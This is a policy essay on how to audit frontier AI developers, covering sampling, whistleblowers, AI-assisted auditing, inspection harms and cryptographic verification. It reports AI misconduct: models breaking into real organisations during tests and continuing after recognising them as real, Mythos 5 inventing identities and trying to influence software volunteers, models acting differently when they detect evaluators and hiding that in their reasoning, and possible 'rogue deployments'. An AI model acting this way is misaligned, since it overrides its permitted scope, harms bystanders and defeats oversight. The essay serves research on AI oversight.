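An auditor who cannot examine every training run can examine a random sample. Suppose a developer carried out 200 runs in a year and failed in ten of them to keep a commitment, such as testing for dangerous abilities partway through. If the auditor checks 30 runs, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 81%. If the developer broke the commitment in only one run, the chance is 15%.

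If *K* of *N* runs break the rule and the auditor checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The table applies this formula to 200 runs.

| Runs that break the rule | Chance of finding one if the auditor checks 30 | If the auditor checks 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
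| 5 | 56% | 84% |
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | Over 99% |

Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated violations than single ones. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding a violation needs to check 51 runs if ten broke the rule, but 190 if only one did. A single violation can still matter most, for example if a company skips the tests on its most capable model.

The auditor could improve on this by checking all the largest runs and sampling the rest. The auditor should also choose the sample after the runs are finished, so that the company cannot comply only in the runs it expects to be checked. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the runs he checks and that the list of 200 is complete. Sampling from the list cannot detect a secret run, because the run would not be on it.

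Sampling and penalties can partly replace each other. If the auditor has a 15% chance of finding a single violation, the penalty has to be almost seven times the gain to deter the violation. A company that breaks the rule ten times is much more likely to be caught, but it may also have gained more.

### Random and targeted visits

Random sampling is inefficient because it sends inspectors to many places where little is wrong. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this inefficiency in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which reports a second experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, this time on the regulator's own inspections rather than the private audits that factories paid for. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories, and the regulator could not direct the extra visits to the factories it suspected most.

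The factories in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits. Yet the regulator was no more likely to find factories emitting at least five times the limit or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and the researchers could not distinguish the change in average pollution from chance.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. The researchers estimated that these factories might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. They also estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This comparison comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits achieved little.

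The deterrence condition helps explain the result, because raising the audit probability does little when the expected penalty is close to zero. Officials had some idea which factories were worst, and they reserved serious penalties for extreme violations. Most of the extra visits went to factories whose violations would probably have gone unpunished anyway.

Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI regulator would mostly have to choose which models, training runs and claims to check, rather than which companies. It might look first at models near a dangerous threshold, teams with a history of incidents and safeguards that have just changed. It should still choose some checks at random. Otherwise, companies could learn what inspectors ignore, and the regulator would not find out how often problems occur where it doesn't expect them.

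### Narrower audits at better times

Auditors can also save effort by examining specific claims instead of a whole company. The Apollo assessment that thezvi describes used six people for four months to examine four claims. At the $1 million per person per year assumed above, it would cost about $2 million, or $500,000 per claim. To stop a company from offering only claims that are easy to defend, an auditor could choose one or two itself from the company's published promises.

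Another option is to require an outside audit only when a model passes a capability threshold, its safeguards change substantially, or an incident reveals a weakness. Most routine model updates would then not need an audit.

Whether a model sets off a capability trigger depends on the test used. AISI's results show how a model could score safely below a threshold on a test with a small token budget but cross it with a larger one. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would show whether a model's results have stopped improving with more compute. Until such methods exist, a developer should report how the score changes with the token budget, and a score that is still rising near the threshold should count as a trigger.

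An audit triggered by an incident always comes after some harm or a near miss, but it keeps costs low because investigators know from the incident where to look. But if reporting an incident leads to an expensive audit, a company has a reason not to report it, so the penalty for concealment needs to be larger than the cost of the audit.

### Sharing evidence

Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university, an audit organisation and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. They often publish only a final score, so others cannot reuse the detailed results. The company promotes a common format for sharing them and argues that using expensive results twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests. It has a stake in the idea because it hosts the collection of results, but the basic arithmetic is sound.

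Regulators could share evidence in the same way. A developer would submit one file with the test logs, the exact model version and the token budget, and each regulator would judge it under its own law. Regulators already share some expertise. METR is a partner of AISI and has a contract to advise the European AI Office. One METR assessment can also cover several companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without people's knowledge.

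If every regulator relies on one file, however, a mistake in it misleads them all, so they could spend part of the savings on repeating a random sample of the tests. If they published everything, developers could train their models on the questions, which is why Vals keeps its test sets private. Regulators would therefore have to exchange the detailed logs in confidence and publish the methods and conclusions.

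### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees already know things that an auditor would need weeks to discover. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees revealed about 17% of reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, more than auditors did. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. These figures exclude frauds that nobody reported, but they suggest that employees are a major source of detection and that rewards make them more willing to speak.

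Whistleblowers are particularly useful for detecting a single violation, which sampling tends to miss. Suppose ten people know that the company skipped a test on one training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40%, while an auditor who samples 30 of the 200 runs has a 15% chance of including that run. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance that at least one does falls to about 10%.

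Protecting employees who use a reporting channel is probably one of the cheapest ways to improve detection, since the channel might need only a few staff. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows how easily such protection can come into doubt. Employees need written rules on what they may disclose, a reporting channel outside the company, and a remedy if the company punishes them for using it.

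A tip from an employee is only a starting point, since the employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. An auditor should use it to decide which records to examine, then rely on those records. Targeting the search this way costs far less than searching everything.

### AI-assisted auditing

Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the best audits will always require some money and time, but that auditors must become much more efficient to keep up with a growing range of risks. If skilled people are the scarcest resource, AI might be able to do some of their work, since a model can read a million log entries, far more than six people could.

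Evidence from 2025 on using AI agents as auditors was promising but far from reassuring. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents a model with a planted hidden goal. A single agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The models were weaker than today's, but the exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers knew there was something to find and could check the answer.

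In summer 2026 the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used newer agents on real evidence and got the unreliable results that Greenblatt described. His account is a reason for caution about unsupervised use, but it covers only one rushed investigation and doesn't give an error rate. Hugging Face's review of agent tests in April supports the same caution, citing research in which recent gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

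AI is therefore better suited to finding violations than to certifying that there are none. Suppose a log contains 10,000 entries, of which 20 show misconduct. An AI reviewer finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other entries. People then have to read about 116 entries instead of 10,000, 16 of which show misconduct. But the reviewer misses four, and if people also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged entries, they have only about a 12% chance of finding any of the four.

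An auditor can measure how often an AI reviewer misses violations by planting known ones in a copy of the log. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted entries, it probably misses about a fifth of similar ones. It may miss a larger share of real violations, since people may hide misconduct in ways the auditor did not think to imitate.

Evaluators also have to decide whose model to use for analysis. METR relied on Anthropic's own models for much of its data analysis at the company, which is convenient and keeps the data in one place, but is a weak arrangement for testing whether those same models behave deceptively. As Krywko describes, Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models change their behaviour slightly depending on whom they think they are talking to, and newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. A competitor's model would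 be more independent, but the developer would have to send its internal records to a rival. An auditor can avoid both problems by running a model with public weights on the developer's premises, though that model may be less capable than the one it is checking.

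## What harm can intrusive inspection do?

Even an inexpensive inspection can do damage. It may delay a useful product, take staff away from safety work, expose secrets, or discourage employees from recording their concerns. Developers have reason to exaggerate these harms and campaigners for audits have reason to play them down, so it helps to distinguish harms that have already occurred in AI from predicted ones.

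| Harm | How inspection could cause it | Evidence from AI, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A release waits for the auditor | Predicted; the main pauses of 2026 followed incidents or government action |
| Lost staff time | Safety staff answer questions instead of testing models | Predicted, though the shortage of such staff is real |
| Leaks | Evaluators hold copies of weights or trade secrets | Predicted |
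| Barriers for small firms | An audit costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one | Predicted |
| Frozen methods | A rule requires a test that later proves weak | Predicted, though evaluators have already had to change their tests |
| Less candid records | Staff fear what an auditor will read | Partly documented, in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals |
| Accidents during tests | A model under test attacks real systems | Documented |

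### Delay, staff time and secrets

An audit delays a release only if the release has to wait for it. SecureBio's review of GPT-6 Astra was cut short by the release date instead of delaying it. The closest thing to a long delay imposed from outside was a government intervention in June 2026, when the Trump administration acted against Anthropic because it feared what hackers could do with the company's models, and Anthropic suspended its newest ones. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

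Earlier that month Anthropic had opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Some customers use these models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, so delay can also make people less safe. The suspension was not an audit, and few audits would be so abrupt.

Auditors may occupy the few people who could be fixing problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of that year, automated checks were flagging faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards, faster than staff could judge them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. An auditor who occupied those staff for a week would have slowed this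 work.

The same account also weakens the claim that a large developer has no staff to spare. That month Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It could presumably find a few people to answer an auditor's questions, but they would need to know the subject, and product engineers may not.

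A leak of model weights through an evaluator would be far more serious than either, and that risk is the main reason developers give for limiting access. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data in particular. The accidents of summer 2026 did not expose Anthropic's own secrets, because the tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems.

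### When people stop writing things down

Auditors depend heavily on what employees have written for one another. If engineers expect an inspector to treat every recorded doubt as evidence against the company, they may voice their doubts only in conversation, or not at all.

Suppose staff notice 100 problems a year and record 90 of them, and an auditor finds 80% of those recorded, or 72. If a harsher inspection regime leads staff to record only 50, even an auditor who misses nothing in the files finds only 50. The company is also worse off, because its managers can no longer look up the 40 problems that staff no longer record.

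These figures are invented, and the evidence from AI is thin. One fired OpenAI employee described a fear of talking to evaluators, but it was fear of the employer rather than the auditor. In its August account, Anthropic admitted that its reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about training environments as false alarms. Few companies would volunteer that if a regulator fined them for each mistake they recorded.

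An inspector can reduce the problem by treating a written concern that received a reasonable response as evidence that the company's procedures work. Penalties should fall mainly on concealment and on known problems that managers ignored.

### When the test causes the damage

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The test environments belonged to Irregular, an outside security-testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the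 two companies.

The models were supposed to attack fictional targets. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data, and it continued after identifying the target as real. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. A research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it identified the organisation as outside the exercise.

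Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a law that led to another 100,000 such runs would produce about four more break-ins, again affecting bystanders, unless evaluators improved their precautions. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

An accident in one inspection can interrupt others. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. Its internal tests soon resumed, but outside tests of unreleased models stopped for "several weeks" and restarted at the end of August, Reuters reported. During that time, outsiders could learn less about how well the newest models could hack.

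The harm can also affect more than one developer, because there are few evaluators. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular replied that the cause was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", meaning that no model had broken out of a sealed test environment. The distinction is fair, but a simple mistake by a trusted supplier is not reassuring. Irregular had raised $80 million the previous year, according to ComplexDiscovery, so it does not seem to have been short of money.

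Government testers have had trouble too. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. These actions included inventing identities and trying to influence volunteers who maintain real software. The institute found no resulting harm.

These cases are poor evidence against giving auditors deep access. Irregular had a working model with some safeguards off, which is much less access than having the weights or the company's internal documents. A developer's own staff can make the same kind of mistake, and Anthropic also found badly configured environments in its internal tests, though none had led to a break-in. The accidents were also useful because they revealed misalignment more severe than Anthropic's pre-release audits had warned of, as the company later acknowledged.

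Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep these evaluations off the internet by default, check that each one is isolated before it starts, state exactly what the model may attack, and monitor the model closely enough to stop it. A mandatory inspection regime would need similar rules for inspectors, and should specify in advance who compensates bystanders harmed by a test.

### Rules that freeze a method

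The new precautions replaced ones that had seemed adequate a few weeks earlier. Before the incidents, Anthropic told the model in its instructions that the test was a sealed simulation. The company now wants evaluators to tell a model what it must not do, because a model given a false description of its surroundings can mistake a real target for a fictional one. A regulation written in June might have required every evaluator to use the older wording.

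Karnofsky warns that premature regulation, and even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly conceived and obstruct progress. Testing methods are changing quickly. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They’re Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognising evaluations, so a test that worked on last year's model may mislead the auditor about this year's. A company required to run an outdated test would waste computing power, and a clean result would reassure people who should still be worried.

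The remedy is for the rule to state what developers must find out and leave the method to guidance that experts can revise. For example, a law might require a developer to find out whether its model can help a novice build a biological weapon, without naming the benchmark. But companies will press for weaker guidance, so each revision needs a public explanation.

### A size threshold in France

Evidence on whether regulation reduces innovation has to come from other fields. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies French labour law, which becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then, for instance, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll.

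The economists followed 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with one dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. The drop might have had another cause, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports rose. Exporting manufacturers usually responded by patenting more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the threshold.

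Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to patents for incremental improvements. Firms that innovated had a reason to pursue innovations big enough to justify crossing the threshold.

An AI audit resembles this law only loosely. The French rules are a permanent cost of employing people, and they apply across industries. The largest AI developers are also so far above any likely threshold for audits that they could not avoid it by staying small. The 5.7% figure is therefore not a good prediction of how much audits would reduce AI innovation.

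AI developers could still avoid audits in similar ways. If audits were required only above a fixed amount of computing power, a smaller developer might train its model just below that threshold. If every new release needed a full audit, a large developer might combine several modest updates into one big one, which would be harder to test. Requirements that grow gradually with risk would weaken both incentives.

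### The first device of its kind

Medical devices provide a closer comparison, because American regulators must approve a high-risk device before anyone can sell it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first device in each category with the ones that followed. The first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones, which implies roughly 28 months compared with 21.

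*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* roughly estimates the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts it at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The Smith School of Business reports that smaller companies were less likely to go first, and that Stern suggested regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing timely guidance.

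*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device for which American regulators had relaxed the rules with types for which they had not. The quantity and quality of new technologies rose in the deregulated group, especially among small and inexperienced firms.

These findings would apply fairly well to a law that made developers wait for approval, because a frontier model is often the first of its kind in some respect and its evaluators may have to invent the test while the company waits. The findings apply much less to an audit that runs alongside development and cannot stop a release. The timescales also differ. If an evaluation that should take 20 working days took 34% longer, the developer would lose about seven more working days, which matters in a fast-moving market but is much less than seven months.

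### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they got from apps.

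ITIF (2022), an American technology-policy think tank, cited the study as evidence of the regulation's harm and described the lost apps as "forced to exit". But those apps had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so most users probably missed few of them. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. This suggests that the law prevented some successful products as well as many unwanted ones.

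It is also hard to know how much of the change the law caused. Apps from six countries outside the EU disappeared at similar rates to European ones, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They relied mainly on timing and on the finding that apps requesting sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

Frontier audits would cover perhaps a dozen wealthy companies, whereas the GDPR covered hundreds of thousands of small developers. Audits would also not restrict how those companies earn money, as the GDPR did by limiting the use of personal data in advertising. The comparison becomes much closer if a badly drafted law also covers every start-up that adapts someone else's model. A fee that is trivial for a frontier developer could then keep a start-up from launching a small product.

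### The dispute over innovation

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of mandatory inspection. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition, and has encouraged "self-policing" instead. The concern is that inspections will slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

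None of the four economic studies measures how regulation affects a race between countries, so this argument depends mostly on how inspection is arranged. Suppose a developer releases three models a year and each waits four weeks for an audit. If work on the next model continues during the audit, every model reaches customers four weeks late, but the delays do not accumulate. The developer could lose some customers because of a four-week lag, but the lag is unlikely to decide which country leads. If development has to stop during each audit, the developer loses 12 weeks of work a year.

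Inspection might also protect an American lead, because an outside security review can reveal how a thief could get to a model's weights. A rival that steals them gains far more than a few weeks. Anthropic says that British and American government testers have "materially improved the security of our systems". Companies are bound to be polite when they thank partners in public, but Anthropic did not have to be so specific.

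Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants audits for all frontier developers, argues for acting soon. "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them," she told the Associated Press. Supporters also argue that customers will adopt AI faster if they trust the audits, and that audits cost less than the pauses that follow an incident.

The claim about adoption is plausible but largely untested. A hospital may well buy sooner if it does not have to do all the checking itself. A new Californian law gives companies another reason to want an audit, because having one can help limit their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But faster adoption is only a benefit if the audit deserves customers' trust, and HireVue's customers may have found its audit reassuring too.

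The claim about pauses can be put as a sum. An audit pays for itself if:

*reduction in the chance of a pause × cost of a pause > audit fees + cost of any delay*

Suppose a team of evaluators costs $6 million a year and a pause would cost the developer $200 million. If the audit delays nothing, it has to cut the yearly chance of a pause by three percentage points to break even. If it also delays a release at a cost of $50 million, it has to cut that chance by 28 points. The amounts are illustrative, but they suggest that developers should worry much more about the delay an audit causes than about its price.

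It is less clear that audits would have prevented the pauses of 2026. METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, and finding such a flaw could prevent an incident. But Anthropic's pause followed accidents during outside testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her and notes that a paper she co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

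That warning complicates the usual picture of companies resisting regulation. OpenAI supports a bill that would place outside evaluators in frontier developers. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. The developers may both believe the warnings and benefit from them. It would be wise to ask whether a small competitor could meet each proposed requirement, whoever proposed it.

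Developers' predictions of harm deserve the same scrutiny. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of Europe's rules for medical devices, notes that until 2026 the evidence that slow assessment reduced innovation there came largely from self-reporting. AI companies could collect better evidence from the start by recording how many staff hours each audit takes and how many days of delay it causes. On present evidence, the opponents' strongest arguments concern small firms and unpredictable approval times, and their weakest is about losing to China.

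### Needless intrusion

Much of the burden of an inspection comes from features that add little to its credibility. The most common is probably open-ended scope. A request for "all documents relating to safety" could occupy a company's lawyers for months, and the auditor would then have to read the documents. An auditor that starts from a specific claim, as Apollo does at OpenAI, can request only the records that bear on it. If those records reveal a problem, the auditor should be able to request more, but should first explain in writing why it needs them.

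An inspection with no deadline leaves a company unable to plan, a problem that makers of new medical devices also face. But the deadline has to allow enough time for the work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, made a similar point about development after OpenAI announced a pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. For audits, the clock could stop whenever the company is late in supplying something, so that it cannot escape scrutiny by stalling. At the deadline, the auditor would publish what the team had established and list what it had not.

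Duplicated requests waste time and increase the risk of leaks. If five evaluators each hold a copy of the same confidential file, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 5%. Evaluators could instead consult a single copy on the developer's premises. They should still repeat some of one another's tests, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

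Some audit requests are unrelated to the claim being checked. An auditor checking who can access a company's model weights does not need the weights themselves or customers' conversations. Test conditions should also be limited to what the claim requires. To test whether a model can find a weakness in a piece of software, an evaluator can put a copy of the software on an isolated machine and does not need to connect the model to the internet.

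## Can compliance be proved without revealing secrets?

The records relevant to a claim are sometimes the ones a company most needs to protect. To show that it trained a model only on the data it declared, a developer might have to disclose both the data and the model's weights. Countries faced this problem in arms control long before AI developers did, and they found a few ways around it. Computer scientists are now working on others.

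### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, and an agreement not to arm would save both sides money. Countries seldom reach one, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a country could remove the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They argue that countries refuse such inspections because inspectors would also see things an enemy could exploit, such as gaps in the country's defences.

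An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating a bad bet, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first requirement is:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which the other side can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. *G* is what the cheater gains from success, and *k* is the cost of the attempt.

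Suppose *λ* is 10%, *S* is 5, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. Monitoring then has to expose at least a third of unfinished attempts. If the weapon is more valuable, so that *G* is 50, the minimum rises to about 78%. Suppose also that the inspected country can safely tolerate monitoring that exposes half of such attempts, but anything more thorough would reveal its defences. The two sides can then reach an agreement when *G* is 30 but not when *G* is 50, even if both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

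The paper's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It did so mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam himself. He had reason to fear inspections, since the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An auditor who treats every refusal of access as evidence of a broken commitment could make the same mistake, so it helps to ask first what else the developer might be protecting.

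Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. AI chips sit in large buildings and are fairly easy to count, as battleships were, but like aircraft factories they can switch uses quickly, serving customers one month and training a forbidden model the next.

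Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block an agreement mainly because any monitoring the other side would accept looks too weak. Three cases, even well-chosen ones, are too few to settle that debate, but the trade-off between transparency and security explains why the same countries limited some weapons and not others.

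### The factory gate and the covered machine

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how narrower inspections can save an agreement. The treaty banned a class of missiles whose mobile launchers could evade satellite detection. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. It later decided that it could not accept these terms itself, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right to enter American plants.

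In the second round, American negotiators asked for close monitoring of a single missile factory. They also devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors watched the gates of a plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. They could check whether any missile leaving the plant was banned without touring the workshops.

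The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The sensor was only one reason for their success. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals' objections to inspection mostly protected the military from embarrassment, and without that change of mind a better sensor might have achieved little.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a different approach called managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. A country that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection". The inspected country may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the treaty, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of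 buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

No country demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so these rules have been rehearsed but not tested in a real dispute. They still apply well to AI. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether only authorised staff can access a model's weights. The company could mask the names of customers and unreleased projects. The auditor could then choose ten of the company's 40 teams at random and compare their access logs with the list of authorised staff. If the company refused to open one team's logs, it would have to offer other evidence about that team.

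### A sealed machine that signs the result

A computer can play the part of the sensor at the factory gate. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a shielded area of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should be unable to read. It lets an auditor test a confidential model with confidential questions:

1. The shielded area starts from published software, creates an encryption key and issues a signed statement of what it is running.
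2. The developer and the auditor check the statement against the hardware maker's signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test software.
3. The shielded area decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a record that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model, software and questions, and the record goes into a public log. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

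This method could check, for example, a developer's claim that a particular model gives toxic replies to fewer than 3% of the prompts in an agreed test. The prototype measured a rate of 2.4%. The developer can later run the same model for customers in a shielded area, and they receive a signed record that their replies came from the model that passed. Britain's AI Security Institute lacked that assurance about GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A sealed machine could provide it if the filters also ran inside the machine.

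The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, compressed to fit. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, while an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) produced 202. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, because the shielding only about doubled the cost of running the model on a standard processor. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on a suitable GPU might have an overhead as small as five times, but they did not build one.

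Compression also changed the model being certified. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. A signed record can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike in dangerous situations.

The sceptic must still trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several kinds of attack on such hardware. The parties could make the result harder to falsify by repeating the test on machines from different makers, but this would increase the risk of leaking the model. If they used three machines, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, an attacker could falsify all three results only if all three machines were flawed, a chance of about one in 8,000. But one flawed machine is enough to leak the model, and the chance that at least one is flawed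 is about 14%.

Nvidia already sells GPUs with this kind of protection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected simple versions of sealed testing to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand a well-funded government. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator faces less determined opponents, so sealed testing is probably the technical method closest to practical use.

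### Proofs that hide their inputs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a computation gave a certain result without showing them its inputs. This requires trust in mathematics rather than in a hardware maker. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then expresses the computation as a series of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, and a false result has only a negligible chance of passing.

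South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs to verify a confidential model's test scores. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended the idea to training. In their system, ZkAudit, a developer commits to its training data and final weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it is correct.

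A photographer could use ZkAudit to check a claim that a model's training images include nothing similar to her own. The researchers ran this audit on a set of about 1,000 flower pictures for $108. But they tested ZkAudit only on image classifiers and a simple film recommender. Proving a single training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, although checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The researchers note that their most expensive audit, at $8,456, cost 0.07% as much as the average financial audit of a large American company. That comparison is little guide to the cost of auditing frontier models, which are many thousands of times larger than the models they tested.

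Proofs about finished language models have advanced much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one use of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own check is far faster but discloses some of the model's weights. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive.

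Seven months later Anthropic released FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The developer takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes around 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors. An evaluator could use FlashProve to check that a reply to a customer came from the model the evaluator had tested.

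Generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. No company would accept that overhead for every customer, but an auditor might accept it for tests. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, so it could cover a million tokens of test material in about two and a half hours. Tests of agents are harder to cover because the work per token grows as the text gets longer. FlashProve's measurements used requests of 1,024 tokens, whereas AISI allowed its agents up to 50 million.

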